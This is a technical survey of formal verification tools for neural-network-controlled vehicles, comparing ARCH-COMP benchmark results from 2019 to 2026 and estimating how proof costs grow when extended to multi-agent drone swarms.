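# Reported limits of verifying several neural-controlled vehicles, compared with military drone swarms

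## What the tools compute and why each added agent costs more

A neural-network control system is a physical system, such as a car, aircraft or drone, in which a neural network computes the control inputs from the measured state. Closed-loop verification means proving a property of the network and the vehicle acting on each other over time, rather than of the network alone. A typical property is that the vehicle never hits an obstacle. A proof covers all starting states at once, whereas a simulation follows one path from one starting state. As Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *POLAR-Express*, no sample of simulations guarantees that every other starting state is safe.

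Several research groups have written tools that attempt such proofs, including NNV, POLAR, CORA and JuliaReach. Each year some of the developers run their tools on a shared set of problems in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition attached to a workshop on applied verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes the eighth round of the competition's category for neural-network control systems (officially AINNCS, called the ARCH neural category below). Four tools took part, and most of the 12 problems concern a single vehicle or machine.

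Military drone swarms pose a larger verification problem because they fly many vehicles together. Researchers have proposed controlling them with policy networks, which are neural networks that turn an agent's observations into actions. How close proofs come to covering such swarms depends on what a tool must compute for one vehicle and how that work grows as vehicles are added.

### One vehicle over two control steps

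At regular intervals, the controller measures the vehicle's state, a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. The network turns those numbers into a control input, such as an acceleration. The controller holds that input constant until the next measurement, while the vehicle moves according to its equations of motion. The time between two measurements is called a control step. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022), which sets out CORA's method, models the loop this way because neural controllers usually run on digital hardware.

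A proof needs an initial set, which is the range of starting states it covers, and a horizon, which is the time or number of control steps for which the property has to hold. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time if it starts in the initial set. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, define it recursively, with R(0) as the initial set and R(t+1) = f(R(t)), where f is one full round of measuring, computing and moving. If no reachable set up to the horizon touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for that long.

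Nobody can compute reachable sets exactly in general. Wang and colleagues note that reachability is undecidable for nonlinear systems, meaning no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system can reach a given state. The tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually others. If this larger set avoids the unsafe region, so does the real system. But if it intersects the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach any of the states in the intersection.

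In a small example, a vehicle drives towards a wall. Its state is one number, the distance d to the wall in metres, and each control step lasts one second. A network with a single neuron sets the speed to 0.5 × max(0, d − 2) metres per second, so the vehicle slows as it approaches and never comes closer than 2 m. The initial set runs from 8 to 10 m. A vehicle starting at 8 m moves at 3 m/s and is 5 m from the wall after one step, while one starting at 10 m moves at 4 m/s and is 6 m away.

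The crudest tool works with ranges alone. It finds a speed between 3 and 4 m/s and a distance between 8 and 10 m, then subtracts the distance covered in one step at the highest speed from the shortest distance, which gives 4 m. That combination never occurs, since only a vehicle that starts at 10 m drives at 4 m/s. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for applying both extremes of control at every state in this way. The computed range after one step is 4 to 7 m, while the true range is 5 to 6 m, and the second step begins from the wider range.

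| | True distance (m) | Ranges, one box (m) | Ranges, initial set cut in two (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 9; 9 to 10 |
| After step 1 | 5 to 6 | 4 to 7 | 4.5 to 6; 5 to 6.5 |
| After step 2 | 3.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 6 | 2.5 to 4.75; 2.75 to 5 |
| After step 3 | 2.75 to 3 | −0.5 to 6 | 1.125 to 4.5; 1.25 to 4.625 |

A tool returns one of three verdicts. For the property that the vehicle stays more than 1 m from the wall for two steps, the verdict is "verified" because the computed ranges never fall below 1.5 m. If the property requires more than 3.8 m after two steps, a start at 8 m violates it, and the verdict is "falsified" once the tool has that counterexample. If the property requires more than 3 m, it is true, but the verdict is "unknown" because the computed range extends down to 1.5 m and no counterexample exists.

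Falsification is a separate search for faults. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) class it among the methods that give weaker guarantees than verification, because it finds faults well but does not prove safety when it finds none. CORA combines falsification with verification. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it first simulates random runs, and if one violates the property, it checks that run again with set calculations, because ordinary simulation is not rigorous.

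By the third step, the single box in the table includes distances below zero, so the crude tool can no longer rule out a crash. The last column shows the usual remedy, which is to split the initial set into smaller boxes and verify each separately. Here, two halves are enough to rule out a crash at step three. Everett and colleagues combined splitting with a fast but loose method and got bounds ten times tighter than those of an earlier, slower method in half the computing time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains a verifier that splits automatically wherever its bounds are inconclusive.

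### Measures of scale

The size of a proof can be measured in several ways. Vehicles present are all the vehicles in the scenario, including any that follow a fixed course. Neural-controlled agents are those whose actions come from a neural network. These two counts can differ from each other and from the number of vehicles the proof covers. For example, the ARCH adaptive cruise control problem has two cars in line, but a network drives only the rear one, while the front car brakes at a preset rate.

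The joint state is one vector containing the states of all agents, and its dimension is the number of variables in it. Two quadrotors with 12 variables each have a joint state of dimension 24. The size of the network is its number of neurons and layers, and the length of the horizon is the number of control steps. The width of the initial set is how much uncertainty about the starting state the proof allows.

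A figure for one of these means little without the others. In the wall example, plain ranges rule out a crash for three steps if the initial set is 1 m wide, but only two if it is 2 m wide. A developer could truthfully report either result. If the initial set is a single point, the proof is just one simulation with careful rounding, which could cover many agents for a long time but would establish almost nothing about safety.

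The number of agents can be similarly misleading, because ten agents that don't react to each other amount to ten separate one-agent problems, however large their joint state is.

Control steps are a better measure of a problem's length than seconds. One ARCH problem, a pole balanced on a moving cart, runs for 10 s with a new control input every 0.02 s, which makes 500 steps. Another, spacecraft docking, runs for 40 s with one input per second, which makes 40 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail on the cart problem because of its high control frequency.

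### How the tools represent sets

The crude tool failed because a range does not record which speed belongs to which distance. Working tools store sets in forms that keep more of this information, and these forms differ in what they keep and how much computation they require.

NNV, a MATLAB toolbox, relies mainly on star sets. A star set has a centre, some direction vectors and a list of linear inequalities. It contains every point reached by adding multiples of the directions to the centre, provided the multipliers satisfy the inequalities. Star sets suit networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Where a neuron's input could have either sign, an exact calculation splits the star into two stars. The alternative, which takes less computation, replaces the bent ReLU curve with the triangle around it. This keeps a single star but includes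 some outputs the network cannot produce. Kochdumper and colleagues report that in a closed loop, the number of sets in the exact calculation grows rapidly over time, and that early methods had to merge them into hulls or boxes, often with large over-approximations.

POLAR uses Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial p paired with an error interval I. It encloses a function f on a box if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the box. In the wall example, the initial distance can be written as 9 + y, with y between −1 and 1. The first speed is then 3.5 + 0.5y, and the distance after one step is 5.5 + 0.5y, or 5 to 6 m. After two steps it is 3.75 + 0.25y, or 3.5 to 4 m. Both results are exact because y links each speed to the starting distance that produced it. Real motion and real networks are nonlinear, so the error interval is rarely zero. POLAR passes Taylor models through the network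 layer by layer. For each neuron, it can use either a Taylor polynomial or a Bernstein polynomial (one built from the function's values at evenly spaced points), whichever leaves the smaller error. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models, but for the plant (the physical system under control).

JuliaReach switches to zonotopes for the network. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. In the plane, two generators make a parallelogram and three make a hexagon. Multiplying by a layer's weights is exact and fast, since the tool only has to multiply the centre and the generators. A ReLU neuron whose input could be positive or negative takes more computation, because the tool encloses the bend in the ReLU function between two parallel lines, and the gap between them becomes an additional generator. Zonotopes are always convex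 and symmetric, but a network's set of outputs is often neither. Kochdumper and colleagues add that JuliaReach loses dependencies between variables when it encloses a Taylor model in a zonotope.

CORA's polynomial zonotopes can multiply a generator by powers and products of the factors, such as α₁³α₂, so the resulting sets can bend inwards, as the true output sets do. CORA replaces each neuron by a polynomial, usually a quadratic, and adds a bound on the error. For a ReLU neuron with inputs between −1 and 1, one such quadratic is 0.25(x + 1)², which lies above the true curve by at most 0.25. The parallel lines of an ordinary zonotope lie 0.5 apart on the same range. The polynomial representation grows with every layer, so Kochdumper and colleagues advise simplifying it repeatedly for deep networks. They also use common factors for the set of states and the set of control inputs, which preserves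 the link between state and input through the step. Wang and colleagues nevertheless class CORA with NNV and JuliaReach, as tools that enclose the range of states. They say POLAR encloses the function that leads from the initial state to the later one, which retains more information but takes more computing.

### Where the growth comes from

The network is hard to analyse even without a vehicle attached. Sasaki and colleagues cite earlier work showing that neural network verification is NP-complete. For problems in this class, a computer can check a proposed solution (here, a counterexample) quickly, but no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For exact calculation with star sets, Kochdumper and colleagues put the worst case at 2^v convex sets for a network of v neurons, which is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets for 100 neurons. Two agents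 with a network of that size each have 200 neurons between them, which squares the worst-case number. Real networks may stay far below the worst case, and over-approximation avoids enumerating the sets, but its result can include states that the vehicles cannot reach.

The over-approximation error from one control step carries into the next. A simple case is the wrapping effect, which arises when a tool has to put a box around a set that is no longer a box. If a square is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it has sides 1.41 times as long. If the tool repeats this ten times, the sides are 32 times too long, although the true set has only rotated. POLAR reduces this effect by keeping part of its error terms in symbolic form and evaluating them late. The interaction between network and plant also increases the error, since a wider set of states produces a wider set of control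 inputs, which widens the next set of states. Wang and colleagues name the state dimension, the length of the control step and the number of steps as the main factors that limit scale.

Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes reduces the surplus, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. Halving the set along every axis gives 2¹² = 4,096 boxes for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, about 16.8 million for two quadrotors, and about 1.3 × 10³⁶ for ten. The verifier of Li and colleagues handles tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously on a graphics processor. Hardware like that could process the boxes for one quadrotor in a single batch and those for two in hundreds of batches, but it would never finish those for ten. In practice, developers split only along the axes where it helps most, as the entrants in the ARCH neural category do, which delays the exponential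 growth but does not remove it.

Interaction between agents adds further uncertainty. Suppose the wall in the example is the rear of another vehicle, whose position may vary by 1 m. The distance that enters the network then ranges over 3 m at the start instead of 2 m. If a network also drives the other vehicle, that vehicle's computed set grows at each step too, and the first vehicle's network receives the larger set as input. In *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) say that several agents are harder to analyse than one partly because small disturbances to one network's input spread through the whole system. An agent that reacts to five neighbours takes in the uncertainty of all five, and its own uncertainty enters the networks of any neighbours that react to it.

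### Counting the terms of a Taylor model

In a Taylor model, a polynomial of degree k in n variables has up to C(n+k, k) coefficients, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With two variables and degree 3, there are ten: one constant, two linear, three quadratic and four cubic. The table shows how this number grows for quadrotors with 12 state variables each, not counting time, which the tools treat as another variable.

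| Quadrotors | Variables | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 91 | 455 |
| 2 | 24 | 25 | 325 | 2,925 |
| 10 | 120 | 121 | 7,381 | 302,621 |

These are the coefficients of a single polynomial, and the tool needs one polynomial for every state variable. At degree 3, that makes 5,460 coefficients for one quadrotor, 70,200 for two and about 36 million for ten. The total grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of agents, which is steep but much slower than the exponential growth from splitting.

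This number of coefficients is an upper limit. If two quadrotors never influence each other, every term that mixes their variables has a coefficient of zero. Variables that start at a known value also drop out, at least initially. In the ARCH quadrotor problem, six of the 12 variables start at exactly zero, which leaves a cubic polynomial in the other six, with only 84 coefficients.

A tool can also reduce the number of coefficients by lowering the polynomial degree. JuliaReach has separate settings for the degree in time and the degree in the state variables, and all the settings that Sasaki and colleagues list for it in 2026 use degree 1 in the state variables. At that degree, ten quadrotors need 121 coefficients per polynomial, which is easily manageable, but the result is less precise. Any nonlinear dependence on the starting state goes into the error interval, where later steps can enlarge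 it. The developer can compensate with a narrower initial set, which weakens the claim, or with more splitting, which brings back the exponential growth in computation.

### One problem per agent, or one per pair

Since the joint state accounts for most of the computation, researchers have looked for ways to avoid it, such as solving a small problem for each agent and its neighbours. In the scheme of Gates and colleagues, every agent has a box that bounds its current state. The tool computes an agent's next box using only that agent's box and those of the neighbours whose states influence it. It does this for all agents, in parallel if the hardware allows, then repeats the process from the new boxes. In a line of vehicles with three state variables each, where every vehicle reacts only to the one in front, each small problem has six variables however long the line is, while the joint state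 of nine such vehicles has 27.

Calculating a separate box for each agent discards the relations between agents. For example, two drones might fly in formation exactly 4 m apart, while the position of the whole formation is uncertain by 3 m either way. A joint calculation can retain the 4 m gap. Separate boxes place one drone between −3 and 3 m and the other between 1 and 7 m, and since the boxes overlap, the tool cannot exclude a collision. A good choice of variables avoids some of this loss. In their vehicle example, Gates and colleagues use the error in the gap as a state variable. The loss does not always affect the result, since Gates and colleagues report the same bounds as from the joint calculation, in far less time. If the joint calculation also reduces its result to a box after every step, it discards the same relations, so using separate boxes loses nothing further.

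How much the method reduces computation depends on how many others each agent reacts to. If every agent's network takes in the states of all the others, each small problem again has the full joint state as input. The method therefore suits swarms whose members respond to a few nearby vehicles, but not swarms controlled by one central network.

The other approach is pairwise verification, which checks every pair of agents separately. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) does this using the position of one agent relative to the other, which reduces four position coordinates to two for agents in a plane. The calculation works backwards from the collision set, the relative positions that count as a crash, to find all relative positions from which the two policies would lead into that set one step later. The tool computes these sets in advance,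 and a check during operation can compare the agents' actual relative positions with them.

A group of N agents has N(N−1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents make 45 pairs and 100 agents make 4,950. Every pair is a verification problem of the same size. If all agents have the same dynamics and the same neural network, one calculation may be enough for every pair.

Pairwise verification omits the influence of third parties. Suppose agent A swerves to avoid agent C and thereby turns into the path of agent B. A proof that covers only A and B leaves out the cause of the swerve. To cover such cases, either the proof has to allow for every input that C could produce, which widens the sets, or the designers have to restrict A's network so that it reacts to one other agent at a time. The requirement that no two drones collide can be stated in terms of pairs, but some properties concern the whole group, such as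 at least one drone reaching the target or the group not blocking itself in a narrow passage.

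## Two-vehicle problems in the ARCH competition, 2019 to 2026

Three of the 12 problems in ARCH's 2026 neural category involve two vehicles: a car following another car, an aircraft descending towards another's altitude, and a spacecraft approaching a second spacecraft. In each, a neural network controls only one vehicle, while the other brakes at a preset rate, holds its course or does nothing. The competing tools prove the car problem safe within seconds. In the aircraft problem, they have found violations at three of the four starting rates of descent, and at the fourth they have proved safety only under simplified assumptions about the pilot. No tool has proved the spacecraft problem in full.

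### How the competition works

Participants choose the problems in the ARCH website's forum, which anyone can join. Developers then apply their own tools and write up the results together. Sasaki and colleagues say the aim is to show what existing tools can do, not to rank them. They also admit that participants had to compromise to agree on a common set of problems, and that these compromises may favor some tools over others.

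Up to 2022, developers ran their tools on their own computers, so a fast result could be due to a fast computer. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes the first edition on shared hardware. Each team now submits a Docker image, a package containing the tool and the software it needs, and all the images run on one server with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. Running times still depend partly on each tool's programming language.

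The competition results also depend on tuning. JuliaReach's developers, for example, choose an error tolerance, two polynomial degrees and the number of boxes for each problem. The published time covers the final run but not the time experts spend finding good settings. In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) suggested a future comparison on unseen problems without any tuning. In 2026, CORA's developers were still adjusting its parameters for every problem.

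The category began in 2019 with three tools, which on average verified fewer than two of the five problems. By 2021 the tools were verifying 60% of all instances (a problem can have several, for example one per controller). In 2022, CORA and POLAR joined the category, and the number of problems rose from seven to ten (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*). By 2023 the tools were verifying 78.3% of instances.

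| Edition | Tools | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | JuliaReach, NNV, ReachNN, VenMas, Verisig and others, not all in every year | 5 in 2019, 7 in 2021 |
| 2022 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR | 10 |
| 2023 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | 10 |
| 2024 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 |
| 2025 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 |
| 2026 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach | 12 |

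POLAR has taken part only once. NNV's most recent results are in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). Its absence in 2026 is not evidence that it failed on anything. The 2026 report, which Taylor Johnson co-wrote, gives no reason for the absence. Johnson had entered NNV in 2025 with Diego Manzanas Lopez.

The 12 problems have stayed the same since 2024. Sasaki and colleagues kept them because several remain open, and they found the verdicts of the four returning tools essentially unchanged from 2025. The three two-vehicle problems have been in every edition since 2022.

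| Problem | Vehicles present | Neural-controlled | State variables | Networks | Control steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 2 | 1 (rear car) | 6 | one, with 5 layers of 20 neurons | 50 |
| VerticalCAS | 2 | 1 (own aircraft) | 3, plus the last advisory | nine, each with 5 layers of 20 neurons | 10 |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 | 1 (deputy) | 4 | one, with 2 layers of 256 neurons | 40 |

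The next table gives the verdicts and times on the shared server. POLAR's only entry predates that server. CROWN-Reach combines a neural network verifier with Taylor models for the vehicle's motion. The figures for VerticalCAS are rates of descent, and the two rules concern the pilot's behaviour.

| Instance | CORA, 2026 | CROWN-Reach, 2026 | JuliaReach, 2026 | NNV, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s | verified, 26.8 s |
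| VerticalCAS, middle rule, 19.5 ft/s | verified, 0.22 s | verified, 0.28 s | verified, 0.02 s | verified, 5.4 s |
| VerticalCAS, middle rule, 22.5 ft/s | verified, 0.13 s | verified, 0.39 s | verified, 0.001 s | verified, 3.6 s |
| VerticalCAS, middle rule, 25.5 ft/s | falsified, 0.07 s | falsified, 0.03 s | falsified, 0.0003 s | falsified, 3.6 s |
| VerticalCAS, middle rule, 28.5 ft/s | falsified, 0.06 s | falsified, 0.03 s | falsified, 0.0003 s | falsified, 3.6 s |
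| VerticalCAS, worst rule, 19.5 ft/s | verified, 0.12 s | verified, 0.27 s | no entry | verified, 3.6 s |
| VerticalCAS, worst rule, 22.5 ft/s | falsified, 0.06 s | falsified, 0.20 s | no entry | falsified, 3.5 s |
| VerticalCAS, worst rule, 25.5 ft/s | falsified, 0.04 s | falsified, 0.03 s | no entry | falsified, 3.5 s |
| VerticalCAS, worst rule, 28.5 ft/s | falsified, 0.03 s | falsified, 0.04 s | no entry | falsified, 3.4 s |
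| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | no entry | unknown (smaller initial set verified, 7 s) | unknown |

### Adaptive cruise control

Each car has a position, a speed and an acceleration, so the two cars have six state variables in total. The rear car's network receives five numbers: the set speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap of 1.4 s, the car's own speed, the distance to the front car and the difference in speed. The network returns an acceleration command every 0.1 s, so the 5 s horizon contains 50 control steps.

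The front car starts between 79 and 100 m ahead at about 32 m/s, then suddenly brakes with a constant command of −2 m/s². The property requires the gap between the cars to stay at or above 10 m plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 s, which is 52 m in total at 30 m/s. In the initial set, the front car's position varies by 20 m, the rear car's position by 1 m, and each speed by 0.2 m/s.

Every tool that has taken part since 2023 has verified this problem, so the tools now differ on it only in time. NNV took more than 50 times as long as JuliaReach. Immrax, a tool based on interval analysis, had the fastest time in 2026, 0.12 s, but it solved a slightly different problem. It cannot hold a command constant between measurements, so its developers assumed that the network adjusts the acceleration continuously. This assumption can change a verdict. On the single pendulum problem, immrax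 reports "falsified", while the other three tools report "verified".

The property also leaves a wide margin. If the rear car held a constant 30.2 m/s from the closest starting position, it would still be about 67 m behind after 5 s by the problem's equations of motion, and the required distance is 52 m. The tools therefore mainly have to rule out dangerous commands from the network, such as hard acceleration while the gap closes. A proof of the property covers a continuous range of starting states, but it does not show that the network can handle an emergency.

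The proof holds for every combination of the two cars' starting positions and speeds, but for only one behaviour of the front car. Harder braking, or braking followed by acceleration, would need a new proof.

### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and the problem is a variant of the better-known ACAS X. Two aircraft approach each other. The own aircraft carries the system and flies at constant horizontal speed, while the intruder keeps its course. A near mid-air collision means they are less than 100 ft apart vertically and less than 500 ft horizontally.

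Once a second, the system gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not descend" or an instruction to climb at a certain rate, but it does not steer the aircraft itself. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The relevant network takes as inputs the intruder's relative altitude, the own aircraft's climb rate and the time until the two aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. It scores each possible advisory, and the system issues the one with the highest score.

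The intruder starts 129 to 133 ft below the own aircraft, which is descending at one of four exact rates between 19.5 and 28.5 ft/s. Each rate is checked separately, so the only uncertainty in the initial set is the 4 ft range in vertical distance. That distance has to stay above 100 ft after each of ten steps, whatever the pilot does within the limits of the advisory.

That last condition is the difficult one because most advisories leave the pilot a choice of three accelerations until the aircraft complies. Over ten steps, those choices allow up to 59,049 sequences. For tools that cannot cover them all efficiently, the competition allows a simpler version with one acceleration per step. The pilot always takes either the middle value (the middle rule) or the value that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder (the worst rule). CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV applied both rules, and JuliaReach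 applied only the middle one.

Whether the property holds can depend on how hard the pilot accelerates. For example, suppose the aircraft starts 129 ft above the intruder and descends at 22.5 ft/s, and the system responds with "do not descend". The pilot may then accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the middle value, the vertical distance shrinks to about 103 ft after two seconds and then grows again. With the weakest, it falls to about 98 ft after three seconds, which violates the property. The verdicts at this rate of descent are likewise "verified" under the middle rule and "falsified" under the worst rule.

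A violation under either rule disproves the full property, since the pilot was allowed to make those choices. The property is therefore false for three of the four rates of descent, and so for the problem as a whole. A "verified" result under one rule is much weaker than the stated property because it covers only one of thousands of ways of choosing. At 19.5 ft/s, both rules give "verified", but this does not prove the property. The worst choice at each step need not be the worst over ten steps, because a slightly different altitude can lead the system to issue a different advisory.

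The aircraft start 25 s from losing horizontal separation, and the property requires them to keep a vertical distance throughout the 10 s horizon. A "falsified" result therefore means that they can break this requirement while still at least 15 s from losing horizontal separation, not that they nearly collide. The proofs also stop before the aircraft meet.

The times are very short partly because the motion is simple. A fixed formula updates the altitude once a second, so no tool has to enclose a continuous flight path. CORA and JuliaReach do not normally support several networks or motion in discrete steps, so their developers wrote special algorithms for this problem. In 2022 and 2023 JuliaReach only simulated it, with ten runs. CROWN-Reach computes bounds on the network's scores at every step and checks that the same advisory has the best score across the whole set. If two advisories were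 possible, the tool would have to follow both.

### Spacecraft docking

In the docking problem, a spacecraft called the deputy approaches a passive one called the chief. The four state variables are the deputy's position and velocity in a plane, measured relative to the chief, so the chief adds none of its own. The equations of motion are linear, which makes them easier to handle than the quadrotor's. A network with two layers of 256 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), sets the thrust once a second for 40 s.

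The property limits the deputy's speed to 0.2 m/s plus an allowance that shrinks as the deputy approaches the chief. The deputy starts at least 99 m away, and if it obeys the limit, it will still be more than 80 m away after 40 s. The problem therefore covers an early part of the approach and does not cover contact between the two spacecraft.

No tool has verified docking for the full initial set in any edition from 2022 to 2026. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the property, the only nonlinear one in the competition, in which both the speed and the distance are square roots of sums of squares. The property cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA's developers report that the computed reachable set "explodes over time" even though simulations look stable. A reachable set depends on the network and the motion, not the property, so CORA would have trouble with docking even if the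 speed limit were simpler.

The initial set makes the problem even harder. Its fastest starting states have a speed of 0.396 m/s, and the limit at the nearest starting position is 0.403 m/s. Some starting states are therefore within 0.01 m/s of a violation before the network acts, so even a small over-approximation will cross the limit.

JuliaReach's results fit this explanation. Its developers can prove the property if they halve the range of starting velocities, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s and leaves a quarter of the initial set's volume. In 2022 and 2023 they could prove it for only about four millionths of the volume, so they have made a great deal of progress even though the verdict is still "unknown". Halving the range both widens the margin and shrinks the initial set, so the result does not show which change helped more.

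In 2024, GoTube, a statistical tool, computed bounds that hold only with a chosen level of confidence, in this case 90%. It verified docking in 54 s for an initial set with half the original radius, but not for the full set. In their 2024 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues called GoTube's results impressive but warned that comparing them with the other tools' results may not be fair, since the other tools produce proofs.

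### One neural-controlled agent per problem

No problem in the 2026 set has more than one neural-controlled agent. The same holds for the ten problems of 2022 and 2023 and for the 12 of 2024 and 2025. The count starts in 2022, so it does not cover the first three editions. VerticalCAS counts as one agent because its nine networks take turns advising the pilot of one aircraft. The double pendulum also counts as one because a single network drives both joints of the same machine.

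The developers of GoTube, one of the competing tools, stated in 2024 that their new version could handle any number of neural network controllers in one system, up from one in the previous version. The competition had no problem on which they could demonstrate this with several vehicles, and none appears in the plans for future editions. In 2024 the participants wanted to add systems that switch between modes of motion. In 2026 Sasaki and colleagues asked for larger networks, richer dynamics and more demanding properties.

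For the problems it contains, the competition provides a kind of evidence that a developer's own paper cannot, because nobody can choose an example that happens to suit one tool. When the problem and the server stay the same, a change in running time must come from the tool. Before the 2026 edition, JuliaReach's developers rewrote their code for Taylor models, and the time on a problem about a cart with a rotating weight fell from 232 to 66 s.

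For VerticalCAS, the summary table in the 2023 report lists times of 0.12 s for CORA, 0.95 s for JuliaReach and 3.18 s for NNV. These are not directly comparable, because the figures for CORA and NNV are averages over all eight instances, while JuliaReach's is the time it took to falsify two of them.

The competition has had no problem with two neural-controlled vehicles, so its results do not show whether the tools could verify one. The cruise control problem would still have only six state variables if a network also drove the front car. The attitude control problem, which concerns the rotation of a single rigid body, also has six, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each verified it in less than 10 s in 2026. The number of variables alone would therefore not prevent the tools from verifying a two-network version of the cruise control problem. The second network would add uncertainty,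 though, because the front car's braking would no longer be known in advance, and no competition result shows how much the computed sets would grow.

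## How dimension, network size and horizon limit the proof for one vehicle

The competition's single-vehicle problems show how much work it takes to verify even one neural-controlled agent. Only two of the 12 current problems, the quadrotor and the airplane, have more than six state variables. The tools disproved the airplane's property, so the competition's only proof for a system of that size is for the quadrotor.

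The table gives the 2026 results from Sasaki and colleagues and the 2025 NNV results from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, all from the shared server. The number in brackets is how many state variables start anywhere within a range. The others start at an exact value.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
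| Quadrotor | 12 (6) | 3 of 64 neurons | 50 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown (smaller initial set verified, 10 s) | unknown |
| Airplane | 12 (6) | under 1,000 neurons | 20 | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s | falsified, 36 s |
| Attitude control | 6 (6) | 3 of 64 neurons | 30 | verified, 5.2 s | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 7.2 s | unknown |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 4 (4) | 1 of 500 neurons | 50 | verified, 8.0 s | verified, 10.5 s | verified, 7.1 s | unknown |
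| Navigation, standard network | 4 (2) | 2 of 64 neurons | 30 | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | unknown | unknown |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 (2) | 2 of 64 neurons | 30 | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 7.6 s | verified, 405 s |
| CartPole | 4 (4) | under 1,000 neurons | 500 | smaller initial set verified, 227 s | unknown | no entry | unknown |

### The quadrotor

The quadrotor's 12 state variables are its three position coordinates, three velocity components, roll, pitch and yaw angles, and three rotation rates. Every 0.1 s, a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons sets the thrust and two torques. Each position coordinate can start within 0.4 m of zero, and each velocity component within 0.4 m/s of zero. Within the 5 s horizon, the quadrotor has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m and stay there.

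CORA proved this in 33 s in 2026. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported that it took 215 s on the same server in 2024, so its developers have since made it more than six times as fast. CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long as CORA in 2026, and its time has hardly changed since 2024. Its developers split the initial set into eight parts along each of three axes and two along a fourth, and the tool verified the resulting 1,024 boxes in parallel.

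JuliaReach could not prove the property for the full initial set, although simulations suggest that the controller works. It succeeded when its developers reduced the range of each uncertain variable from ±0.4 to ±0.004. The smaller set is 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, so it has a trillionth of the original volume. Covering the full set with boxes of that size, at about 10 s per box, would take about 300,000 years. Larger boxes might also work, but they would have to be much larger to make the calculation practical.

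NNV returned "unknown" in both 2024 and 2025, which its developers attribute to over-approximation. GoTube, the statistical tool, verified the quadrotor in 8 s in 2024, but only with 90% confidence. POLAR's developers have published their own quadrotor run outside these editions.

With the narrow initial set, JuliaReach handled the quadrotor's 12 variables and 50 control steps in about 10 s. It took 7 s for attitude control, which has six variables, 30 steps and a network of the same layout. The difficulty therefore came from the wide initial range of six quadrotor variables at once, rather than from having 12 variables. Those six each start within a range of 0.8, compared with 0.01 for each variable in attitude control.

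The number of neurons seems to matter less among networks this small. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons and the quadrotor's has 192, and both problems run for 50 steps, yet CROWN-Reach finished the unicycle in 10.5 s. The comparison is rough because the unicycle has fewer variables, starts within much narrower ranges and uses a network with only one hidden layer.

Even the successful proofs cover less than a swarm would need. The property restricts altitude but not horizontal position, which a collision proof would also have to bound. The equations of motion leave out wind, and the proofs assume that the network receives exact measurements. Adding either kind of uncertainty would widen the computed sets at every step.

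### Two quadrotors that react to each other

CROWN-Reach's 1,024 boxes provide a basis for estimating how much computation a second quadrotor would add. The following figures are illustrative because the competition has no two-quadrotor problem to measure.

Suppose each quadrotor's network also receives the other's position and velocity. A box of starting states for the first quadrotor is then not enough to bound its behaviour, because its network's output also depends on the second quadrotor. If each quadrotor's starting states still have to be split into 1,024 boxes, the tool has to combine every box for the first with every box for the second, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 combined boxes. CROWN-Reach averaged 3.4 s per box in 2026, and at that rate the calculation would take about 41 days.

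If the quadrotors did not interact, the tool could verify them separately with 2,048 boxes in just under two hours. Their interaction therefore accounts for almost all of the 41 days.

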